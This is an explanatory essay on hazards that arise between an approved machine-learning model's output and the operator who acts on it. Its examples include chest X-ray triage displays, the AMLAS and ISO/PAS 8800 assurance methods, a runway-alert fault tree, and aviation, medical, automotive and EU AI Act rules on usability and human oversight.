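# Hazards between a certified AI model and the interface that presents its outputs

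## From a model's output to an operator's action

An interface hazard arises between a machine-learning model's output and the action of the person relying on it, and can lead to harm even when the model meets every requirement set for it. For example, a chest X-ray model may score an image correctly while the hospital's viewing software fails to show the score. A driver-assistance system may return control to a driver who does not notice the chime. In both cases, engineers could repeat their tests of the model and find nothing wrong.

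The operator is the person who acts on the output, such as a pilot, a driver, a radiologist or another clinician. Aviation has the longest experience of the problem, because pilots have acted for decades on what cockpit displays show about automatic systems. Driver assistance and medical imaging now raise it too. Adverse-event reports on medical devices include harm from the way people used a device as well as from faults in it.

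These three sectors use machine learning to different degrees. In the well-known aircraft cases, engineers wrote the control laws and mode logic as explicit rules, and nothing in the system learned from data. In driver assistance, a learned model usually finds lanes and vehicles in the camera images, while conventional software times the driver's inattention and triggers the warning. In medical imaging, a learned model produces the score. The aviation evidence is therefore relevant to displays, alerts and human expectations, but much less relevant to how learned models fail.

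### Hazards, safety and the tested component

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition of a system that is necessary for an accident but does not make one certain. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on software with machine-learned parts, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The hazard exists even if the robot runs like this for weeks without hitting anyone.

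Safety is a property of the whole system. A model can injure people only through a machine it controls or through people who act on its outputs, as when a physician follows software's suggestion of an unsafe radiation treatment. *Safety* distinguishes this property from reliability, which is how consistently a component performs as specified. Reliable components can still cause an accident when they interact in unexpected ways, when a design assumption is false, or when someone runs the system outside its planned conditions. The chapter compares making a model more accurate to thickening the walls of a gas tank, an illustration it borrows from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure will be higher, and a relief valve may protect people better.

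Component assurance is evidence that the model alone meets its stated requirements on defined inputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes a related distinction between verification, which checks that components meet their specifications, and validation, which checks that the system is fit for its safety purpose. A safety case, which is broader than either, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Component assurance is one piece of that evidence.

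For a medical imaging model, component assurance mostly consists of a few statistics. When the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a chest X-ray triage product from the Korean company VUNO, the published file (FDA, 2024) included a test on 716 stored X-rays. Three radiologists had established that 242 of them showed a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. The test measured how the software performed without a radiologist using it.

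Sensitivity is the share of images with the condition that the model flags. VUNO's software flagged 231 of 242, or 95.45%. Specificity is the share of images without the condition that the model leaves unflagged, which was 457 of 474, or 96.41%. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the software counts an image as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. VUNO's acceptance criterion was based on the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random image without it. This had to exceed 0.95 and was 0.988. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so a model can meet the criterion whatever threshold a hospital later uses.

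The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition. In the test set it was 34%, far above what most clinics would see. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With VUNO's figures the formula gives 93% in the test set and about 21% where one image in a hundred shows a pneumothorax.

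Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A score of 0.62 is well calibrated if about 62 of every 100 images with that score show a pneumothorax. A model can rank images almost perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because ranking requires only that positive images score higher than negative ones. The National Academies advise developers to calibrate on data that reflect conditions after deployment as closely as possible. Probabilities fitted to a test set in which a third of the images are positive would be much too high in a clinic where one image in a hundred is positive.

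### The path of one score

Suppose a patient with chest pain has an X-ray and a model returns a score of 0.62 for pneumothorax. The patient does have a small pneumothorax, and the model met its accuracy requirements in testing. The output path is the chain of steps from the raw score to what the radiologist does.

Software first compares the 0.62 with a threshold, or possibly two. *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), a specification for exchanging and displaying radiology results by the standards initiative Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), notes that a model may have an internal threshold for issuing a result at all, which the regulatory process may fix. A hospital may then set its own threshold for display. If the model's threshold is 0.5 and the hospital has chosen 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the model issues the 0.62 as a positive result, but it is never displayed. The model's published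 sensitivity therefore no longer describes what the radiologist sees.

A score that passes becomes a label. Lunit's product sheet for its chest X-ray software (2025) describes one engine that looks for abnormalities and another that identifies normal images. Their results lead to labels such as "Normal flagged" and "Less suspicious" and to a pre-filled normal report. Labels become dangerous when they cover findings outside the model's scope. VUNO's software covers only pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). If a results panel displays "other findings: normal" where the developer meant "not assessed", a hurried radiologist may overlook a lung nodule that the model was not built to detect. The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, proposes that every AI platform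 send a list of the abnormalities it evaluated, with sensitivity and specificity for each.

The label must then get from the AI server to the picture archive, or PACS, where hospitals store and view scans. Results usually travel in DICOM, the shared format of medical imaging, but *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that viewers do not uniformly support DICOM's structured forms for AI output. When a display cannot present a result, IHE allows it to notify the user, write to a log or "fail silently". If it fails silently, the 0.62 is lost, and the screen looks the same as it would for a patient with healthy lungs.

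Transfer can also reverse a result or deliver it too late. One way to encode a negative finding is to send "finding: pulmonary embolism" with "absent" attached as a subordinate modifier, but IHE did not adopt this method. A receiving system that misses the modifier would display an embolism when the model's result was negative. IHE accepts that some results may arrive after the radiologist has read the images. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards are stricter and require the analysis to be in the archive before a human reader starts. The College calls the message that analysis is complete essential for patient safety.

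Designers also choose where the result appears on the screen. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes overlays and annotations in the radiologist's ordinary viewer, as well as priority scores that only change the order of the worklist. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* states that most common detection tools put their findings in a separate window outside the reporting workflow. VUNO's software flags the study in the worklist or viewer and leaves the original image unmarked. If a hospital shows that flag only in the worklist, a radiologist who opens the study by searching for the patient's name does not see it.

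An operator may overlook a result even when it is clearly displayed. IHE gives the example of a chest scan with eight lung nodules, whose sizes, margins and other details, together with the scan's other results, make 43 separate items. IHE proposes a hierarchy that shows the main results first and lets the radiologist open the rest. This reduces the crowding, but the radiologist may never open a pneumothorax result placed one level down.

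Hospital data suggest that unopened results are common. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that run automatically on X-ray films of the heart's arteries at the Montreal Heart Institute. The models processed 413 studies in under seven weeks. Clinicians' use of the results rose over six months, reaching roughly 110 procedures a month. The hospital had not promised that anyone would read every result, so this was not a failure, but it would have been wrong to assume in a safety analysis that every result had a reader.

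Even when radiologists see the label, they need to understand it as the developer intended. VUNO's software is cleared to help prioritize the worklist, and the FDA document excludes stand-alone use of its results for clinical decisions. A screen that reads "PNEUMOTHORAX 62%" suggests a diagnosis and a probability, but an uncalibrated triage score doesn't support either. The risk of misunderstanding grows as the result passes from the radiologist to other clinicians. *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations* calls it essential for the reader of a report to know that an algorithm made an observation, which data it used and how it reached the result. An emergency physician who mistakes the label for a radiologist's finding may insert a chest drain for a small pneumothorax that needed only observation.

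Software increasingly prepares the operator's action as well as presenting the model's output. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read, an Aidoc tool that generates preliminary report text from a chest X-ray. The easiest thing to do with a draft on the screen is to sign it. Suppose the draft correctly describes a pneumothorax but omits the broken rib that caused it, because the model's requirements don't cover fractures. A radiologist who would have found the fracture when reading unaided may sign a report that omits it.

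That last mistake is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to rely on the absence of one, despite other available evidence. A radiologist shows the same bias by dismissing a faint line on an image because the software didn't flag it. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which automated function is active or what it will do. For example, a driver may let go of the wheel, believing that the car is steering, when only the cruise control is on. A radiologist who assumes that the software has analysed an image it skipped makes a similar mistake.

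### The limits of the definition

A model error is a wrong output, such as a score of 0.62 for healthy lungs. An interface hazard arises after the model, in how its output is handled, displayed or interpreted. Retraining the model would not fix an interface hazard such as a viewer that drops results.

Faults that occur before the model runs need yet another kind of repair. The chest X-ray system in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* passes an image to its models only if the file header gives an accepted type of X-ray and names the body part as "CHEST" or "THORAX", so images with blank or unusual entries are not analysed. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns that headers may be incomplete and that names of studies and series vary widely. In Montreal, Kadoury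 and colleagues counted 92 failures among 607 jobs, all because the retrieved study contained no images of the type the model needed.

Any of these can lead to an interface hazard, depending on what the operator sees afterwards. The Montreal platform shows an explicit reason whenever a model did not run, so the operator can tell that the analysis was skipped. A blank space there would look like a negative result, and the hospital would then have to correct the display as well as the condition that stopped the model from running.

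Plain misuse is use that the operator knows, or has been clearly told, is outside the product's purpose, such as running an adult model on a child's X-ray despite an on-screen warning. Whether an action counts as misuse depends partly on the interface. A physician who treats patients based on a flag is misusing it if the screen states that the flag serves only to order the worklist. But when the screen shows only "PNEUMOTHORAX", the label is the hazard, because treating patients based on it is a foreseeable response.

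Published classifications do not always divide failures this way. AuntMinnieEurope's *What AI still can't do for radiographers* describes a scheme, presented by the radiographer Nikolaos Stogiannos, that groups failures by whether they arise in the model, the infrastructure around it or the human users, with automation bias in the last group. Interface hazards fall into both the second and third groups, and classing automation bias as a user failure can draw attention away from the screen that encouraged it.

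Complaints from practice are even harder to sort. Clinicians in Montreal gave 140 negative ratings over 13 weeks. They cited a missed finding in 41 cases, disagreement with a measurement in 33, unclear or verbose text in 24, the wrong image series or side of the body in 19, and delay in 14. A wrong side could come from image routing before the model or from the display after it. The counts are not error rates, because the ratings covered only 14.9% of returned reports, and Kadoury and colleagues caution that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than others.

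The definition is hardest to apply when the model's output is wrong and a better display would have exposed the error. Suppose now that the patient has no pneumothorax and that the model returned 0.62 because a fold of skin resembled the edge of a collapsed lung. The software had computed which region drove the score, but the screen showed only "pneumothorax suspected". A radiologist who saw the region would have recognised the fold. The output is a model error, yet the model may still meet its requirements, since a specificity of 96% allows about four false positives in every hundred images without the condition. The display omitted the region before this patient arrived and will omit it for the next false positive, so it is also an interface hazard. Correcting either the model or the display would have helped.

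Without a limit, this reasoning would make every model error an interface hazard, because someone could always imagine a display that would have revealed the error. A workable limit is to require that the information needed to reveal the error was in the system, or easy to compute, when the operator acted. If the model had returned 0.02 for an obvious pneumothorax, with no region and no sign of uncertainty, a display would have had nothing to reveal, and the error would have been the model's alone.

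Classifying a problem as an interface hazard does not determine how to fix it. VUNO's clearance as a triage product excludes directing attention to specific parts of an image, so its developer could not simply add a marker. Markers also carry risks. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that annotations embedded permanently in an image cannot be "unseen" and may anchor a trainee's judgement. It favours layers that the reader can switch off.

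### What "certified" means

In the strict sense, certification means that an authority has issued a certificate that a product meets set requirements, as aviation authorities do for aircraft designs. European authorities grant type approval to vehicles, while in the United States manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. These decisions apply to an aircraft, a vehicle or one of its systems, and few machine-learning models hold a certificate of their own. People who call a model "certified" often mean that some authority has accepted it.

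US regulators use different terms for medical products. The FDA tells consumers that "FDA certified" is not the same as approved, cleared or authorized, and that it does not issue registration certificates to device facilities. Nearly all medical AI in the United States is cleared. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the agency's public list through the end of 2025, which found that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices were cleared through the 510(k) route. To clear a product this way, the agency must find it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

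VUNO's comparison product was Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE, which had the same two target findings and a pneumothorax sensitivity of 94.53%. Newer kinds of model also use the 510(k) route. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a clearance for detection software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to particular tasks. Aidoc's First Read has a Breakthrough Device Designation, which can speed up a review but does not permit sale.

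Approval, in the broad sense, means certification, type approval or regulatory clearance. A safety case differs because the developer writes it, whether or not a regulator demands one. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the National Academies cite as a good example, calls for evidence and reasoning behind each safety claim. These claims can be about what an operator will notice and do, which the accuracy figures in a clearance file don't measure.

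## What a model's approval covers and which rules reach the interface

Most approvals rest on assumptions that somebody else has to check. A requirement such as "the model shall detect at least 90% of signs" describes the model, but the justification for 90% is in the safety analysis of the surrounding system and may depend on a pilot braking within three seconds. An assumption about what the operator will notice, understand or do, and how fast, is called an operator assumption, and testing the model cannot confirm it.

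An assessor can therefore trace an approval's accuracy figure back to the analysis that produced it and mark where that analysis relies on assumptions instead of evidence.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a single machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised version, using a self-driving car's stop-sign detector as the example. The method is voluntary, although England's National Health Service has issued guidance on applying it to healthcare.

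**Stage 1, scoping,** assigns the component its share of the system's safety requirements. The stop-sign detector must find a sign in 95% of frames when the car is within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Scoping links these figures to hazards of the whole car. It relies on the car's own safety analysis being right, which is an explicit assumption in the AMLAS argument.

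With a camera running at 30 frames a second, a detector could report 18 false signs a minute and stay within the 1% limit. This may be harmless if later software waits for several consistent frames before it brakes. But if a designer wired the same detector straight to a warning light, the driver would soon start ignoring the light.

At Stage 1, Hawkins and colleagues also advise developers to consider human oversight, and problems such as automation bias, when they allocate requirements. This advice is optional, because it appears in a note and their guidance marks required steps only with the word "shall". In their example of a cancer-screening model, the safety requirements depend on how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the output. If a clinician reads every scan, the developers may accept a higher miss rate from the model. That allowance is credit for the operator, the reduction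 in risk that a safety analysis attributes to a person catching or correcting a fault. If clinicians later rely on the model and check its output less closely, the accepted miss rate becomes too high, even though the model still meets it.

Scoping is harder when the output is advice. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping was a significant challenge with the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together how a recommendation could contribute to unsafe treatment.

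**Stage 2, requirements,** turns the safety requirements into measures that developers can train and test against. For the stop signs, the measure is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how often its detections are correct and how well it locates them. The detector must reach this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, obstruction and damage to the sign. A combined score could hide a weakness in one of its parts, so the developers must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. This stage shows that the measures match the safety requirements, but any mistake made in Stage 1 carries over.

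In **stage 3, data,** the team shows that the data sets are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough for those requirements. In the example, the images came from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removed irrelevant signs. It also added synthetic images of heavy rain. This evidence is reliable only if the description of where the system will operate is accurate.

In **stage 4, model learning,** the team documents how it trained and chose the model. Several candidates may meet the requirements with different rates of missed and false detections. The best balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If the model alerts a person, those consequences include how the person reacts to repeated false alerts, which training records cannot show.

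**Stage 5, verification,** tests the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Where possible, the team also proves mathematically that small changes to an image will not change the result. Verification provides the strongest evidence in the sequence and is what people usually mean when they call a model "verified". It does not check whether Stage 2 set the right requirements.

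**Stage 6, deployment,** checks that the model still performs when it runs as part of the target system. The stop-sign model has to run on a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the tests on the car's hardware. The 2025 version has developers log their assumptions about hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs the model will receive. The 2021 version calls for tests in operational scenarios, which it defines as including interaction with users. One example is a six-month hospital trial of a retinal-disease system whose results clinicians can override. An AMLAS safety case may therefore contain evidence about operators, but an assessor cannot assume it does.

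Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a prostate cancer system revealed hazardous conditions that the design stages had missed. One was a "true positive classification but under-annotated tissue map", in which the classification was correct but the map marked too little tissue. A pathologist who relied on the map could underestimate the extent of the cancer. The finding led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis, the input to Stage 1.

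Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS needs to be combined with guidance on the wider system. A completed AMLAS safety case is good evidence about a component, but it doesn't justify relying on a clinician or driver to catch the component's errors. That justification has to come from the system's own safety case.

### ISO/PAS 8800 in cars

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, applies it to the same stop-sign detector. The requirements and data are nearly identical to those in AMLAS, but the specification adds formal duties between the AI team and the team responsible for the vehicle.

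The vehicle around the AI is the "encompassing system". Its engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, how fast the car may travel, how hard it can brake and how many frames must show a sign before the car responds. They set these figures under ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 governs how the AI team refines and meets its part of the requirements.

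The AI team must also report back any requirement that the system does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs, so that the vehicle team can compensate. For example, if the detector fails in thick fog, the vehicle team might decide to hand control to the driver when fog appears. This moves the problem from the model to the interface. The solution then depends on whether drivers notice the request to take over and respond in time, which is outside the scope of the AI component.

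In the BSI example, the detector sends its results to a database of nearby objects, decision software reads the database, and the car brakes or steers without a driver reading a display at any step. Hawkins also mentions that the software may reject an image that is too dark or noisy, which could trigger a safe state in the vehicle. In a car with a driver, that safe state might well be a warning. An assessor should check whether the final validation, in which the manufacturer confirms the safety requirements in the complete vehicle, included ordinary drivers.

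### A runway alert, from the aircraft to the model

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through every step from an aircraft-level safety target to a model's accuracy figure. The example is a research design for an emergency braking system. A camera films the area ahead of a taxiing aircraft, a neural network detects "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew when they approach a restricted area. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the alert.

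The analysis first classes the severity of losing the alert, or of the alert malfunctioning, as minor, meaning that it would slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase the crew's workload. Aviation guidance allows minor failures up to once per 1,000 flight hours. The failure counts as minor because the pilots are supposed to look out, see the sign and slow down. Their lookout is the primary safety barrier, and the alert is an extra layer for when they are distracted. If the alert were the main protection, its failure would be more severe and the model would have to meet a stricter target.

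Pai then builds a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to its causes. The top event is a malfunction of the alert, which can be missing when needed or sound when not needed. The causes below it are a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, errors in its logic and a malfunction of the braking controller. The controller can fail through its own logic or because the machine-learning component gives it a wrong result. Pai follows normal practice in assigning no probabilities to logic errors in conventional software, but does assign one to the machine-learning component, because a learned model can run exactly as built and still miss signs at a measurable rate.

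The component's budget for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If an aircraft passes two such signs per flight, the budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The network does not have to be that accurate on every image. It examines 12 images in succession, and the component confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the chance of failure is

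P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The budget is just met at *p* = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. In this way a target of one missed sign in 5,000 becomes a requirement to find the sign in 90% of single images.

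The calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that consecutive video images are not. If glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that one sign in ten produces no alert, which is 500 times the budget. Pai uses the independent model only to set the requirements, and says developers must verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences. The assessor therefore needs results for whole approaches to a sign, not just a report of 90% recall on single images.

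Pai calculates that a test with about 26,400 independent samples would keep the measured error rate close enough to the true one. A camera could record that many frames in a few taxi runs, but they would not be independent because they would show the same few signs repeatedly.

The design treats the pilot's reaction time as fixed at three seconds. It also assumes a taxi speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a detection distance of 85 metres and braking at 6 metres per second squared. At that speed the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to examine its images. If the network uses all of that time and the pilot takes four seconds to react, the aircraft stops about 15 metres beyond the sign, even though the model has met every requirement.

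The fault tree has no branch for this outcome because it ends when the alert appears. Pai takes the three seconds from an earlier study of the same design, and none of the model's requirements would prompt anyone to measure that time. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX also assumed a pilot response time, in that case to conventional software.

Pai's derivation also omits false alerts. It covers only situations in which a sign is present, and assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for one. Pai leaves false positives to future work and warns that the current requirements are too optimistic without them. Confirming a sign after five detections instead of six would reduce missed alerts but increase false ones. Crews who had braked for several non-existent signs might also take longer than three seconds to respond to a real one.

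### Which rules are binding

Other rules do address what reaches the operator, but they differ in legal force. The table covers aviation, medicine, cars and the European Union's cross-sector AI Act. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft rule published for comment.

| Rule | Subject | Force | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Flight-deck equipment in large aeroplanes | Binding in the US | In effect since 2013 |
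| 14 CFR 25.1322 | Alerts to flight crews | Binding in the US | Current version in effect since 2011 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists or works with people | Guidance | March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation | Proposal | June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal | November 2025 |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability of medical devices | Voluntary standard | 2015, amended 2020 |
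| FDA human-factors guidance | Usability tests of medical devices | Recommendation | February 2016 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Evidence for AI in medical devices | Recommendation | Draft issued January 2025 |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards without a fault, including misuse | Voluntary standard | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | December 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Binding for type approval where countries apply it | In force since January 2021 |
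| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed | Binding for type approval where countries apply it | In force since September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Transparency and human oversight | Binding law with delayed application | In force since August 2024 |

Manufacturers often use a voluntary standard to show that they have met a binding requirement, and a regulator may ask for a good reason if they don't use one.

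### Aviation: displays, alerts and the human role

The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1302 applies to flight-deck equipment whatever its underlying technology. The manufacturer must show that trained crew members can safely perform all tasks associated with the equipment. Information must be clear, unambiguous and available in a way that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage errors reasonably expected in service.

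Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allows several kinds of evidence, including similarity to an earlier design, analysis, simulator evaluations and tests in the aircraft. Similarity would be weak evidence for a new kind of alert. For the runway example, the relevant evidence would be simulator sessions in which busy crews receive the alert unexpectedly and researchers measure how long they take to brake.

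The alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, is more specific. Crews must be able to detect and understand an alert in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur together. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. The designer must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, so a manufacturer installing Pai's system in a new airliner would have to address false alerts even though the model's requirements leave them out.

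Applicants for new large aeroplane designs must follow both rules. A new version of an older aircraft may keep some earlier requirements, so an assessor should check its certification basis, the list of rules and rule versions that apply to it.

Europe has similar specifications for flight decks and is preparing rules specific to AI. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies aviation AI by its relationship with the user. Level 1 AI assists a person, as the runway alert does. Level 2 AI makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no real-time human intervention. The agency writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, a question that applies directly to Pai's three seconds.

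Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. It has objectives for human factors and explanations to the user, as well as for learning assurance, which is evidence about the model and its data. Applicants have to consider which outputs need an explanation, how to present it and when the user needs it. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At Level 3 the user may be remote or absent, so the interface problem becomes supervising the system from a distance rather than noticing an alert.

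NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards turning this guidance into rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes human factors, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Waller's slides on the proposal, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show over-reliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors. The change is sensible because engineers can test for over-reliance in a simulator.

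AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal is the first of two stages. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second notice would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Until then, an applicant cannot show compliance with NPA 2025-07 in any legal sense. EASA also told Halldale that it would at first limit how safety-critical an AI system may be, and would not allow systems to keep learning in service.

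*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes in its references that the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, a joint document from the standards groups EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, was also still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

### Medicine: usability and AI guidance

IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for making medical devices safe to use. The manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies the mistakes they might make, and works out which could cause harm. It then tests early designs and evaluates the finished interface with representative users. The process covers normal use, which includes honest mistakes. The manufacturer can also use it to identify deliberate abnormal use, but not to control the risks of that use.

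For the chest X-ray software in the previous section, this would mean asking radiologists to work through a realistic list of patients. Some studies would have a flag, some would have none, and some would have failed to reach the model. The test would show whether radiologists could tell a negative result from a missing one.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends a similar final test, in which users perform critical tasks without help. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if someone performs it wrongly or not at all. The agency suggests testing at least 15 people from each group of users, which is usually enough to reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one user in ten would misread a label, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one who does, but if the figure is one in 100, the chance falls to 14%. A usability test with no errors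 is therefore weak evidence of how often errors will occur across thousands of readings.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance applies specifically to devices with AI. It recommends that manufacturers describe the user interface and how the device fits into clinical work, and that labels explain the model's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations. The draft also discusses usability evaluation separately from the model's performance. Neither document is binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach.

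Binding law supports both. Since February 2026, US quality-system rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to define usability requirements when they design a device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking into account users' training and surroundings. An assessor can therefore expect to find usability records even when a clearance's public summary contains only accuracy figures.

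### Cars: misuse and the driver's attention

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may fail to recognise an unusual vehicle, or a driver may misunderstand what the car can do. Manufacturers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as reading a phone while a driver-assistance system steers. They look for situations in which this could cause harm, change the design or the information given to drivers, and evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A sentence in the owner's manual is a weak defence when the car's behaviour encourages the misuse.

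UN Regulations 157 and 171 turn part of this into conditions for type approval, but they rest on opposite assumptions about the driver. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver may stop watching the road but must be able to take over. The car must monitor whether the driver is available. After issuing a takeover request, it must normally allow at least ten seconds before starting an emergency stop procedure. This minimum fixes an operator assumption in law. A manufacturer that meets it has complied, but still needs evidence that drivers of its own car notice the request and regain control safely in that time.

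Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. The car must monitor the driver's engagement and give increasingly urgent warnings when it lapses. Manufacturers must guard against mode confusion and over-reliance, and must not mislead customers about the system's abilities. Approval involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents and tests of the vehicle on tracks and public roads. The test drivers know what the system does, so their performance is poor evidence of what a new owner will understand.

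The United States does not apply these UN regulations, so an assessor there may have only the manufacturer's own evidence on driver monitoring and takeover requests.

### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop or market a system, to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, foreseeable misuse and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

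This last duty is unusual because it names a psychological effect in law. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the duty's legal consequences and concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism is convincing, because a provider could warn about automation bias in a training module while a hospital gives its radiologists too many scans to have time to question the software. A record of completed training would not show whether the radiologists could resist the bias under those conditions.

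The Act's articles apply directly to most medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, although the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to change this. For aircraft and cars, the Act instead requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account in future sector rules. NPA 2025-07 proposes such rules for aviation. For cars, Article 14 is therefore not currently a type-approval test.

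Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Assessors should take the dates from the current consolidated text of the Act, because many guides still give the original ones.

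### Questions to ask of an approval

A file that gives no answer to one of these questions has left part of the interface unexamined:

- Did the tests measure the model's raw output, or what the operator receives after thresholds, filtering and formatting?
- Which of the model's requirements are less strict because a person is supposed to catch its errors, and what evidence supports that credit?
- How much time does the safety analysis allow the operator, and has anyone measured the response of typical operators who were not expecting the alert?
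- Who analysed false alerts, and did they consider how people respond after several of them?
- What does the operator see when the model does not run, or runs outside its approved conditions?
- Did the usability tests use the same display, threshold and instructions as the product in service?
- Which of the rules cited in the file bind this product today, and which are guidance or drafts?

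## Finding the hazards between output and action

Pai's fault tree stops at the runway alert, so it cannot show what happens if a pilot misreads the alert. To find such hazards, an analyst has to follow the output through to the operator's action and what the operator sees afterwards.

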